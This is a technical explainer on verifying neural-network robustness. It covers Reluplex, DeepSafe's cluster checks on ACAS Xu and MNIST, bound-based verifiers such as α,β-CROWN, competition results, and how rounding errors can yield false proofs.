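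The two-input network shows why repairs need a limit. Suppose the radius is 0.5 and the search has reached the centre, (1, 0). B must score at least as high as A, so simplex can raise f at node h2 to 0.35, which brings B's score to 1. But b is still 0. Reluplex can repair the node by moving x2 to 0.35, which makes b equal to 0.35. However, x2 also feeds h1, so A's score rises to 1.175 and f has to rise again, to 0.4375. Four more such repairs move x2 to 0.4375, 0.4594, 0.4648 and 0.4662. Each one closes three-quarters of the remaining gap to 0.4667, so in exact arithmetic the repairs would never finish. After the fifth repair, Reluplex splits on h2. In the active case f and b are equal by definition, and simplex can directly find a solution such as (1, 0.5).

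Splits can be nested, and a contradiction may appear long after the split that caused it. If Reluplex has made eight nested splits and traces a contradiction to the fifth, it undoes the sixth, seventh and eighth at once instead of trying their other cases. SAT solvers, which handle true-or-false formulas, use the same technique, called conflict analysis.

The search always ends because the solver repairs each node only a limited number of times before a split, and once every node's state is fixed, only a linear problem remains. Katz and colleagues prove that the procedure is sound and complete. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but their program rounds numbers for speed.

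### Fixing nodes in advance

Reluplex also uses the limits on some variables to work out tighter limits on others, a step called bound tightening. In the diamond of radius 0.4, x1 lies between 0.6 and 1.4 and x2 between −0.4 and 0.4. These limits imply that x1 + 0.5·x2 is at least 0.4. (The exact minimum is 0.6, because the two inputs cannot both be at their lowest values in the diamond.) h1 is therefore always active, so Reluplex replaces its ReLU constraint with a linear equation. The same calculation puts x1 + x2 − 1 between −0.8 and 0.8, which leaves h2 undecided.

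A smaller region usually fixes more nodes. In a diamond of radius 0.1 around (0.5, 0), the sum entering h2 is at most −0.3, so h2 is always inactive and B always scores 0.3. A scores at least 0.35, so the region is safe, and showing this takes no splits. DeepSafe benefits from this because its clusters are small. Gopinath and colleagues calculate lower and upper limits for each input within the cluster and pass them to Reluplex with the formula.

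*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) measured the effect on several image classifiers. On every network, the number of ReLUs that bounds could not fix grew with the permitted L∞ change. Networks trained to resist adversarial changes had a significant fraction of ReLUs that stayed in one state, which makes these networks easier to verify. On one of them, the number of undecided nodes rose abruptly once the permitted change passed 0.1, the size it had been trained to withstand.

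Tightening continues throughout the search because every split adds a new limit. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10% of the nodes, the tighter limits determined the states of all the others. Tightening and lazy repair explain most of the gain over general-purpose tools. On eight simple test questions about ACAS Xu networks, Reluplex answered each within 93 seconds, while the best of five other solvers answered only three within four hours.

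An earlier method by Bastani and colleagues avoided splits by checking only a neighbourhood so small that no ReLU could switch. Katz and colleagues point out that it is unclear what this method should do when a node is exactly on the boundary between its two states. This happens at the centre of the two-input example, (1, 0), where x1 + x2 − 1 is 0, so h2 can switch however small the region is.

Reluplex uses a related shortcut when the sum entering a node can fall only a tiny amount below 0. It can ignore the negative part of the range and treat the node as active. Any solution it finds this way is valid. If it finds none, it must restore the full range before it can call the formula unsatisfiable.

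The method depends on functions made of straight pieces. Katz and colleagues expected it to extend to max-pooling, a step in many image classifiers that keeps the largest of several values. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) builds on Reluplex to verify convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights across the whole image. A smooth activation function such as the sigmoid has no straight pieces, so the tester would have to approximate it first.

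### Why some questions stay hard

Improvements of this kind are unlikely to make every question easy. Katz and colleagues showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input to a ReLU network satisfies a given set of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

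The proof turns a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem consists of true-or-false variables and a list of clauses such as "p or q or not s", and the task is to make every clause true at once. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, so that "not s" becomes 1 − s. A single ReLU can then test the clause:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (p + q + (1 − s)))

y is 1 if at least one of the three parts is true, and 0 otherwise. The network computes one such y for each of n clauses, and its last node adds them up. Its output can reach n only if some choice of values makes every clause true. A method that could quickly check which outputs any network can reach would therefore also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

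The inputs of a network can also take values between 0 and 1, which the construction has to exclude. To do this, Katz and colleagues require ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and a very small number ε. As printed, this condition excludes nothing. At x = 0.5, for example, the expression is 0, which is allowed. The theorem does not depend on this detail, since requiring ReLU(0.5 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.5) to equal 0.5 would leave only 0 and 1. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, gives a construction that needs no such condition, because a fractional input never scores higher than the number of clauses satisfied by the same input rounded to 0s and 1s.

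The other half of the proof, that a solution is quick to check, also needed work. Katz and colleagues check a proposed input by running the network on it. But a real number can have endless digits, and *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) points out that the argument needs a limit on the numbers' length. An expanded version of that paper, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), proves such a limit directly. The standard argument that Wurm describes starts instead from a list of which nodes are active. This list reduces the network to linear constraints, which a computer can solve quickly.

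The 2021 paper shows that the problem is NP-hard even with a single layer and simple constraints. Wurm also cites a result by Soltanalian that, under a standard assumption, no sound and complete verifier is fast on average even after small random changes to every weight and bias, so the difficulty isn't limited to a few unlucky combinations of weights.

A counterexample is also easier to check than a proof that none exists, because it is a single input that anyone can confirm by running the network. Proving that none exists is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, as Wurm notes, and nobody knows how to keep such proofs short in every case. The proof for the two-input network at radius 0.4 has only two cases, but a network with 30 undecided nodes could need about a billion.

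### Checking a grid of points instead

DLV, the tool that Huang and colleagues built for their exhaustive search, replaces the continuous region with a finite set of points. The user specifies a set of small changes, called manipulations, such as raising or lowering a value by one step. DLV applies them repeatedly, from the original input to the edge of the region, and checks whether the label changes along the way. This suits digital images because each colour value of a pixel is one of 256 whole numbers.

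For a continuous region, the result depends on the size of the steps. Huang and colleagues prove that the whole region is safe if an exhaustive search finds no change of label and the manipulations are minimal, meaning that the label cannot change between two neighbouring points with the same label. They acknowledge that calculating minimal manipulations is impractical.

A coarse grid can miss a counterexample. For the two-input network at radius 0.5, B wins only in a small triangle near the top corner, which fills 0.4% of the diamond. A grid centred on (1, 0) with a spacing of 0.2 has 13 points in the diamond, and the network labels all of them A. A spacing of 0.1 gives 61 points, including the counterexample (1, 0.5). The tester could not tell from the first result that the grid was too coarse. If the inputs could only change in steps of 0.2, however, the first result would be correct,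 because no real input would fall in the triangle.

In a similar example, Huang and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a point lies above or below a curve, then checked a square region that the network's class boundary crosses. The network gave all nine points on their grid the same label. DLV then manipulated two of the 20 nodes in the first hidden layer, mapped the results back to the input and found a change of label. It repeats this process in deeper layers, using the general-purpose SMT solver Z3 to choose steps fine enough to reproduce those of the previous layer. Exact calculations often made the steps too small to be practical, so DLV accepts an approximate match.

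A full grid is impossible for an image, since the number of points grows exponentially with the number of values that can change. DLV therefore selects the values that differ most from the layer's average, divides them into groups and treats the groups as independent. On a digit classifier, Huang and colleagues selected at most 150 of the 21,632 values in the first hidden layer. If DLV then reports an image as safe, the result covers only changes to the selected values.

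Katz and colleagues object that a proof from DLV holds only if the chosen points represent the region correctly, whereas Reluplex also rules out failures between those points. Huang and colleagues reply that Reluplex has to encode the whole network at once. Katz and colleagues had demonstrated it on 300 ReLU nodes, while the digit classifier had 630,016. Huang and colleagues also doubt that treating the inputs as continuous helps much. Their doubt is reasonable for images, where there are no points between grid values, but not for sensor readings such as distance and speed, which can take any value in a range.

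### Clustering by L2 and checking by L1

Reluplex cannot handle L2 distance, so Gopinath and colleagues used the radius r from their L2 clustering of the ACAS Xu data as an L1 radius in the solver question. The L1 ball lies inside the L2 ball, so any counterexample in it is also in the cluster's region, but a proof that there are none covers only the L1 ball.

With two inputs, the diamond fills 64% of the disc. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, and in five dimensions the volume of the L1 ball is 0.267 × r^5 and that of the L2 ball is 5.264 × r^5. A proof therefore covers about 5% of the region by volume. The boundaries of the two balls meet only where a single input changes. If all five inputs change by the same amount, the L1 ball extends only to an L2 distance of 0.447r from the centre.

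The unchecked part can contain counterexamples. In the two-input network, the diamond of radius 0.4 around (1, 0) is safe. The input (1.22, 0.33) lies in the disc of the same radius, at an L2 distance of 0.397 from the centre, but B outscores A there, 1.4 to 1.385. The L1 ball may also miss the data that produced the cluster. The three stars in the clustering example gave a centroid of (1/3, 1/3) and a radius of 0.654. The nearest star, (0, 0), has an L1 distance of 0.667 from the centroid, so an L1 check with that radius would cover none of the three.

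A tester could enlarge the L1 ball until it contains the whole L2 ball. With five inputs, this takes a radius of √5 × r, or about 2.24r. If the formula is unsatisfiable there, the entire cluster region is safe. But the larger ball has 2.8 times the volume of the L2 ball, so the solver may return a counterexample from outside the cluster region, which doesn't show whether the region itself is safe. Gopinath and colleagues propose using a verifier that supports L2 directly, or extending Reluplex to do so. Their MNIST checks avoid the mismatch by using L1 for both the clustering and the solver.

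## Reading the solver's answers: the DeepSafe experiments

Gopinath and colleagues tried DeepSafe on one ACAS Xu network and one digit classifier. They proved that nearly half of the regions they checked on the ACAS Xu network were safe, but they proved none safe on the digit classifier. The counts below come from their 2017 preprint. In the abstract of the 2018 conference version, they mention "many" safe regions but give no figures.

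### The ACAS Xu run

ACAS Xu began as a lookup table that maps sensor readings to advisories and takes up over 2 GB of memory, which may be too much for certified avionics hardware. Katz and colleagues describe a prototype that replaces the table with 45 neural networks, which together need less than 3 MB. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five advisories are "clear of conflict", which lets the drone keep its course, and weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turns to the left or right.

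Gopinath and colleagues had 2,662,704 inputs with known labels for the network they tested. Label-guided clustering produced 7,100 clusters with more than one member, averaging 375 members each, and 146 with a single member. They ran Reluplex on the 40 densest clusters, with a limit of 12 hours per cluster.

| Result | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Reluplex ruled out all four wrong labels (safe) | 18 |
| Reluplex ruled out some wrong labels and timed out on the rest | 9 |
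| Reluplex timed out on all four | 3 |
| Reluplex found a counterexample | 6 |
| No result in the preprint | 4 |

The reported results add up to 36, and Gopinath and colleagues do not explain what happened to the other four clusters.

Domain experts confirmed that the 18 safe clusters were safe, although each proof covers only the L1 ball inside the cluster's L2 region. In the nine clusters with partial results, the network has targeted robustness against the labels Reluplex ruled out. This could be enough for a tester worried about one particular error, such as "clear of conflict" when the drone should turn sharply. However, the preprint does not list these labels, so readers cannot tell which errors the proofs exclude.

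If the solver times out on a cluster, we still don't know whether the cluster is robust, but the tester can reduce the radius and try again, because a smaller region may be provable. Katz and colleagues proved an ACAS Xu network robust around one input at five L∞ radii. The proof took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, or about four hours, at 0.1.

The preprint also misstates the size of the network. It gives "8 hidden layers and 300 ReLU activation nodes per layer", which would make 2,400 nodes. According to Katz and colleagues, two of whom (Katz and Barrett) also worked on DeepSafe, each of the 45 networks has six hidden layers and 300 ReLU nodes in total. The figure of eight probably includes the input and output layers. A reader relying on the preprint would think that Reluplex had handled a network with eight times as many nodes.

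### Judging the counterexamples

The property a solver checks may not be the one the designers need. Katz and colleagues had already encountered this problem with ACAS Xu. They expected "clear of conflict" never to be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder was distant and much slower than the drone. Reluplex found violations in 35 of the 36 networks they checked. The behaviour turned out to be acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, which may be a turn even when the intruder is far away.

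In another test, the vertical separation was large and the previous advisory was a weak left turn. Katz and colleagues expected the network to repeat that advisory or give "clear of conflict". Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither. The output also disagreed with the lookup table, so the error was genuine. The planned remedy was retraining.

For the six DeepSafe clusters with counterexamples, Gopinath and colleagues asked the networks' developers which counterexamples were likely to be valid. The developers wanted the intruder's heading and both speeds to match those of nearby inputs that the network labels correctly. Gopinath and colleagues therefore fixed these three inputs, let only distance and direction vary, and ran two more checks on each cluster:

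- On the "centroid plane", the three fixed inputs have the same values as the centroid, and the radius is still r.
- On the "maximum plane", they have the combination of values that occurs most often in the cluster. If this plane is a distance d from the centroid plane, the radius becomes √(r² − d²).

If r is 0.5 and d is 0.3, for example, the radius on the maximum plane is 0.4. This keeps the search inside the cluster's L2 region, but it can extend beyond the L1 ball that the original check covered. If the gap of 0.3 comes from a single input, a point at the edge of the new search area has an L1 distance of 0.7 from the centroid. The second check can therefore find new counterexamples as well as filter out old ones.

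The new questions were unsatisfiable for two of the six clusters. For the other four, Reluplex again found counterexamples on one or both planes. Gopinath and colleagues illustrate four of these counterexamples. In two, the network advised a strong left turn when the correct advisory was a strong right. In the others, it advised a strong right turn when the correct advisory was "clear of conflict" or a strong left. The experts accepted the counterexamples as valid but considered them small-range or border cases of little importance. They described ACAS Xu as fairly robust.

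Clearing a cluster in this way does not prove it safe. The original counterexample still exists at some other heading or speed, and the two planes cover only a small part of a five-dimensional region. The centroid plane may not meet the developers' criterion, since the mean of several known speeds need not equal any of them. Checking a plane for every combination of heading and speeds in the cluster would follow the criterion more closely but take many more solver queries.

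Calling a region "unsafe" also doesn't show how much of it is affected. In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues measure this for a related system for small drones. They group adjacent inputs with the same label and cover each group with boxes that contain no known input with a different label. If the verifier Marabou finds a counterexample in a box, they divide the box and check the pieces, and continue until the unsafe pieces are below a minimum size. The robust volume ratio is the proportion of the box's volume that they prove safe. In the two-input network from the previous section, B wins in 0.4% of the diamond of radius 0.5, so the corresponding ratio would be at most 99.6%.

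Irfan and colleagues also analysed their networks together with the movement of the aircraft. They proved that, under certain assumptions about this movement, a drone that followed the advisories would avoid a collision even though the networks were not locally robust everywhere. This makes it plausible that some of the DeepSafe counterexamples are harmless too, but doesn't establish it, because the proof applies to different networks.

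### The MNIST run

Gopinath and colleagues clustered the 60,000 MNIST training images by L1 distance, which produced 3,029 clusters with a single image and 4,524 larger ones. The larger clusters averaged about 13 images, compared with 375 inputs on ACAS Xu. The researchers ran Reluplex on the ten densest clusters, again with a limit of 12 hours each.

Reluplex found a solution for every wrong label in eight of the ten clusters. In the two densest, it found one for every wrong label except the one that scored lowest at the centroid. With nine wrong labels per cluster, 88 of the 90 questions had solutions. Gopinath and colleagues do not say whether Reluplex proved the other two unsatisfiable or ran out of time. For some of these solutions, the network may have output a third label. The images in the preprint include altered 1s that the network labelled 8, 4 and 3.

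Gopinath and colleagues did not find this surprising, because earlier work had shown that small changes easily fool MNIST networks. However, the two experiments are not directly comparable. The ACAS Xu checks covered only part of each cluster's region, while the MNIST checks covered all of it. An attacker can also change 784 inputs in an image but only five in an ACAS Xu encounter. The preprint does not give the radii of the MNIST regions or describe the digit network, so the results can't show which network is more robust to changes of a similar size.

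### When a correct answer misleads

If the cluster hypothesis fails for part of a region, a correct answer from the solver can still mislead the tester.

In the two-input network, for example, the region is a diamond around (1, 0) and the expected label is A. But suppose the correct label is B wherever x2 is above 0.3.

- At a radius of 0.4, the solver proves that the network labels every input in the diamond A. The tester calls the region safe, but the network is wrong about the top 3% of it, which includes (1, 0.35).
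- At a radius of 0.5, the solver returns (1, 0.5), which the network labels B. The tester records a failure, but B is the correct label.

A false counterexample is easier to notice, because the solver returns an input that an expert can examine. When the solver proves a region safe, it returns no input, so the tester has to search the region for mislabelled inputs. For ACAS Xu, the tester can sample inputs from the region and look up their advisories in the original table. For handwritten digits, human judgement is the only standard for the correct label. Gopinath and colleagues converted Reluplex's solutions to images and inspected them, but they do not describe how they decided which digit an altered image showed.

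### Proofs that disagree with people

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, deliberately looked for wrongly labelled inputs in regions where a network's answer does not change. They call these inputs invariance adversarial examples. Given a correctly classified image x, an invariance adversarial example is an image x* such that:

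- x* is within a distance ε of x
- the network gives x* and x the same label
- people give x* a different label from x.

Images that people cannot recognise as any digit do not count.

Their automated search takes a test image, such as an 8, and compares it with training images of other digits. It rotates and shifts the training images slightly, which doesn't change the digits they show, and uses the closest one to guide its changes to the test image. To change as few pixels as possible, for example, it divides the differences between the two images into groups of pixels and tries applying only some of the groups, which may be enough to turn the 8 into a 3.

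Tramèr and colleagues generated 100 images for each type of change. One of them also altered 50 test images by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit on the change. They then asked 40 people to label 100 images each, half of which were unaltered. They counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of the raters agreed on a new label.

| Permitted change | Method | Share of images that people relabelled |
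|---|---|---|
| L∞ distance of 0.3 | Automated | 21% |
| L∞ distance of 0.3 | By hand | 26% |
| L∞ distance of 0.4 | Automated | 37% |
| L∞ distance of 0.4 | By hand | 88% |
| Small number of pixels (L0) | Automated | 55% |

The raters were reliable on ordinary digits: they all gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered images.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network that Zhang and colleagues had published in 2019. For 87% of the MNIST test images, a proof guarantees that this network gives the correct label under any change up to an L∞ distance of 0.4. On the 100 automated images at that distance, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched the raters' on only 63% of the images (60% in the paper's introduction). On the handmade images, the match was only 12%. The proof is mathematically correct, but people would often give the changed image a different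 label from the one it guarantees.

Networks trained to be robust did worse on these images than an ordinary network. On images that people had relabelled at an L∞ distance of 0.3, the ordinary network agreed with the new label 33% of the time, while a network trained to resist changes of that size never did. At 0.4, the same two networks agreed on 51% and 16% of the images. The image sets were small, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but Tramèr and colleagues also found that agreement fell as they trained networks to resist larger changes. Even networks trained for distances below 0.1 did worse than the ordinary network.

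A network can be this insensitive and still score well on MNIST because MNIST contains only centred, straightened digits and may have no images like the altered ones. The network can therefore rely on features that identify a digit in MNIST but not in handwriting generally. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of counting the pixels above half brightness. In MNIST, this count is a fairly good guide to whether an image shows an 8, even after L∞ changes of 0.4.

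These results show the limits of using the separation between classes to choose a radius. Yang and colleagues' measurements show that balls with an L∞ radius of 0.3 around MNIST training images of different digits never overlap, but people relabelled 21 of the 100 automated images at that distance.

DeepSafe's MNIST regions could have the same problem. The successful L0 alterations changed an average of 25.9 pixels, and each pixel can change by at most 1, so the average L1 distance was at most 25.9. If DeepSafe's regions had radii of about this size or larger, the correct label may have changed for some of the 88 solutions.

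A better distance measure would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect one is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. Under a perfect measure, every image of a 3 would be closer to any given 3 than any image of another digit is, so anyone who had the measure could label a new image by finding the nearest labelled one. In their example from photographs, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple takes an L2 change of 19, but random noise of the same L2 size is imperceptible. A network that ignores every change of this size would miss the pineapple, but a tester who chooses a smaller radius would not check whether the network ignores the harmless noise.

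### How little the experiments covered

Gopinath and colleagues checked 40 of the 7,100 ACAS Xu clusters with more than one member, or 0.6%. The 18 they found safe are 0.25% of the 7,100. They tested only one of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. On MNIST, they checked ten of 4,524 clusters, or 0.2%.

The 40 clusters were also the densest, so a tester can't assume that the success rate of 18 in 40 holds for the rest. Irfan and colleagues chose about 1% of their boxes at random, so their results give a better estimate for the other boxes.

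Robustness may also depend on the advisory. *SafeDNN*, by Pasareanu, describes a later analysis of ACAS Xu in which researchers found the network highly robust when it advised "clear of conflict" but more vulnerable when it advised a weak left, strong left or strong right turn. Gopinath and colleagues do not give the labels of their 18 safe clusters. If most were "clear of conflict", the results would be little evidence that the network is robust when it advises a turn.

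Checking all 7,100 clusters at 12 hours each could take up to 85,200 hours, or almost ten years on one computer. A thousand computers could finish in about 85 hours. But some clusters would still time out, and the space between clusters would remain unchecked.

A more ambitious approach would list every safe region in a chosen part of the input space. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, note that this problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a 3-SAT problem. They therefore look for safe regions with probabilistic guarantees.

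## Choosing a verifier today and checking its proofs

Katz and colleagues followed Reluplex with Marabou in 2019, and the studies of activation patterns and small-drone networks described earlier both used Marabou. The verifiers that now win competitions work differently. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) observe that the best tools seem to be converging on a design that combines linear bounds, calculated on graphics processors (GPUs), with a strategy called branch and bound.

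Unlike Reluplex, which searches for a counterexample, a bound-based verifier calculates a lower bound on the margin (the expected label's score minus the highest other score) across the whole region. If that bound is above zero, the region is safe.

### Passing linear bounds through the layers

Suppose that the sum z entering a ReLU node lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. The node's state is then undecided. The straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph never goes below the graph, so

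ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

If l is −0.5 and u is 0.3, the line is 0.375(z + 0.5). It is exact at both ends and least accurate at z = 0, where it gives 0.1875 instead of 0. CROWN, the method behind several current tools, uses a parallel line through zero, uz/(u − l), as the lower bound. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) sets out the whole procedure.

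The verifier starts with the margin, which is a weighted sum of the nodes in the last hidden layer. It replaces each undecided node by its lower line if the node's weight is positive and by its upper line if the weight is negative. This gives a lower bound on the margin in terms of the previous layer. The verifier repeats this step until the bound depends only on the inputs. It needs l and u for every node, which it finds first by running the same procedure on each earlier layer.

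For an L∞ region of radius ε, the smallest value of the final linear expression is its value at the centre minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. For an L1 region, the largest absolute coefficient replaces the sum, and for an L2 region, the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients replaces it. This method can therefore check L2 regions directly, which Reluplex could not do for DeepSafe's ACAS Xu clusters.

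In the two-input network from the section on constraint solving, A scores ReLU(x1 + 0.5·x2) and B scores 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + 0.3. Take all inputs within an L∞ distance of 0.2 of (0.4, 0.5), with A as the expected label. The first node is always active. The sum entering the second lies between −0.5 and 0.3, so the upper line above applies:

margin ≥ x1 + 0.5·x2 − 0.75·(x1 + x2 − 0.5) − 0.3 = 0.25·x1 − 0.25·x2 + 0.075

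At the centre this is 0.05, and the coefficients add up to 0.5, so the lower bound is 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.05. Because this bound is negative, the verifier cannot yet prove the region safe. Bounding the two scores separately would have given −0.55.

Almost all of this work is multiplying large tables of numbers, with the same operations for every node. A GPU performs thousands of these operations at once and can process many regions together. Simplex suits a GPU less well because each pivot depends on the result of the previous one.

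### Branch and bound

When the bound is not good enough, the verifier divides the problem into smaller ones. In the example it can split on the undecided node:

- If the node is inactive, B scores 0.3 and A scores at least 0.35, so the margin is at least 0.05.
- If the node is active, the margin is 1.7 − x1 − 1.5·x2. This is smallest at (0.6, 0.7), where it is 0.05.

Both cases are safe, so the region is too. The verifier could instead cut the region in half at x1 = 0.4. The undecided node has a narrower range in each half, and the linear bound is 0.05 in both.

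For a larger network, the verifier keeps a list of unproved pieces. It discards every piece with a positive bound, splits the others and calculates new bounds. It stops when the list is empty, when it finds a counterexample or when time runs out. Splitting the inputs works well for five sensor readings but not for 784 pixels, since cutting each pixel's range once would produce 2^784 pieces. PyRAT, a French verifier, splits the inputs on small problems and the ReLU nodes on larger networks.

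α,β-CROWN, developed mainly at the University of Illinois, adds two improvements to CROWN. The "α" part adjusts the bounds by gradient ascent to make them as tight as possible, and the "β" part carries the conditions from each split into the bound calculation. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, combines bounds with the kind of conflict analysis that Reluplex borrowed from SAT solvers.

Results from Song and colleagues suggest that verification depends heavily on splitting. They ran CROWN's bounds without splits on five MNIST networks, checking each image against one wrong label. At an L∞ radius of 0.015, the bounds proved all 99 regions safe on the smallest network but only 30 of 99 on the deepest. At a radius of 0.1, they proved none safe on any network. Some of those regions probably contain adversarial examples, but bounds alone cannot identify them.

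### The verification competition

Kaulen and colleagues ran seven tools in a 2025 competition, on machines of equal cost. Each instance in the competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Related instances form a benchmark, and the time limits within a benchmark can total at most six hours. The teams voted 16 benchmarks into the regular track, and nine more formed an extended track.

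A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and nothing for "unknown" or a timeout. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer, so guessing raises its score only if more than 15 guesses in 16 are right. Faster answers get no extra points. The best tool on each benchmark scores 100 and the others get a proportion of that, so the highest possible total for the regular track is 1,600.

| Tool | Regular-track score, 2025 | ACAS Xu, solved of 186 | TinyImageNet, solved of 200 | VGG-16, solved of 18 | Place in 2026 |
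|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 186 | 175 | 18 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 186 | 153 (and 1 wrong) | not entered | 4 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 185 | 103 | 14 | 3 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 183 | 5 | not entered | 6 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 110 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 186 | not entered | 15 | 11 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 161 (and 1 wrong) | not entered | not entered | 12 |

Thirteen tools took part in the July 2026 edition. Ladner and colleagues again place α,β-CROWN first. Vibecheck, a newcomer from Stony Brook University, came second.

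The overall ranking is a poor guide for a tester with one particular network. nnenum came sixth in 2025 partly because its team entered only 11 of the 16 benchmarks, yet it solved every ACAS Xu instance without a GPU or a paid licence. Licences may also decide the choice of verifier, because α,β-CROWN needs the commercial optimiser Gurobi for some problems, NNV and CORA need MATLAB, and PyRAT is closed source.

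The shape of the region also affects the choice of verifier. Until 2026, the competition's standard file format could not express linear constraints that combine several inputs, which an L1 region requires. The new version can, and it also handles nonlinear operations. But Ladner and colleagues report that tools still fell back on the old version for constructs they did not recognise, so a tester with DeepSafe-style regions should first check that the chosen tool accepts them.

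### What has changed since DeepSafe

The ACAS Xu benchmark uses the ten properties from the original Reluplex study. Kaulen and colleagues note that the original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum all solved each of the 186 instances within the 116-second time limit, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. On the first few instances, nnenum took less than two seconds each and α,β-CROWN took about eight, most of which was probably start-up time.

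These results make a full check of DeepSafe's 7,100 clusters look feasible. One competition instance can cover all the wrong labels at once. At 116 seconds per cluster, the check would take at most nine and a half days on one machine, compared with almost ten years at DeepSafe's 12-hour limit. However, the competition properties are not DeepSafe's clusters, so the results don't guarantee that a modern tool would settle the 12 clusters on which Reluplex ran out of time.

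The largest network in the 2025 image benchmarks was VGG-16, a photograph classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 instances, 17 of them with proofs. This was easier than one might expect for a network this size, because some instances let only one pixel change, though others let all 150,528 input values change.

TinyImageNet and CIFAR-100 are better tests of ordinary robustness. Their networks have between 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters, the time limit was 100 seconds, and the benchmarks exclude images whose robustness basic bounds could prove. α,β-CROWN solved 175 of 200 instances on TinyImageNet and 129 of 200 on CIFAR-100.

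Faster verifiers do not make networks more robust. In another benchmark, which uses fully connected networks trained on digits and small photographs, α,β-CROWN solved 153 of 180 instances. It found counterexamples in 131 of those 153, which resembles DeepSafe's results on MNIST.

The difficulty of verifying a network depends on more than its size. The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more undecided nodes. α,β-CROWN solved 171 of the benchmark's 220 instances, while nnenum solved only 24, even though some of the original networks came from ACAS Xu.

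### Cheap checks first

NNV, from Vanderbilt University, runs its methods in order of cost:

1. Run the network on a fixed number of inputs from the region and look for a counterexample.
2. If there is none, calculate a loose approximation of all the outputs the region can produce.
3. If that does not prove the property, calculate a tighter approximation.
4. If that also fails, calculate the exact set of outputs where possible, until the method reaches an answer or time runs out.

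A tester can follow the same order with any combination of tools. The loose approximation may be enough for a region deep inside a class, so the tester can save the slower analysis for harder cases. For an unsafe region, NNV's exact analysis can return the complete set of counterexamples, which shows how much of the region is affected.

NNV's own scores were modest, so the order alone does not make a tool fast. The quality of the bounds matters more.

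### How a proof can be wrong

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity found that a proof in exact arithmetic may fail on a computer that rounds its numbers. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, so a network that adds 16,777,216 to 1 and then subtracts it gets 0 instead of 1.

An attacker can exploit this gap. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard found adversarial examples for inputs that a complete verifier had declared robust. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and colleagues built networks with a backdoor that the verifier missed because of rounding.

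The verifier's own arithmetic is another source of error. A proof depends on the sign of the final bound, so a small error matters when the bound is close to zero. Song and colleagues show that the worst-case error in their calculation grows linearly with the number of layers if the weights are small, but exponentially if they are large. PyRAT's developers designed its bounds to stay sound despite rounding. With other tools, a tester can treat a barely positive bound as "unknown".

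Rounding also caused problems in the competition itself. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another, so they published a second set of results that accepts a counterexample if it misses the required condition by no more than 0.000001.

The two sets of results differ sharply on CIFAR-100. In the main results, NNV came first with 190 claimed proofs out of 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29. These add up to 219, so at least 19 instances received both a claimed proof and a counterexample, yet neither tool lost points. In the second set, NNV was penalised for 19 wrong proofs and its score on the benchmark fell to zero. α,β-CROWN's total rose to the maximum of 1,600. NNV's errors may come from a method its team had added for large networks, which gives only probabilistic guarantees.

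Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules for 2026. A counterexample must now lie exactly inside the region, and the organisers run it through the network in a fixed software environment. If the output clearly violates the property, the counterexample can show that another tool's proof is wrong. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still earns its points, but the counterexample does not count against another tool's proof.

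Ordinary software bugs can also produce false proofs, which are hard to notice when no tool finds a counterexample. SoundnessBench therefore plants counterexamples that standard searches are unlikely to find. All 50 of its regions are unsafe, and α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in each. NeuralSAT found 30 but wrongly reported 12 other regions as safe, while CORA found none and wrongly reported 18 as safe. The main results awarded points for these false proofs, and only the second set of results penalised them. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark, so that tool's perfect score is less informative than the other tools' errors.

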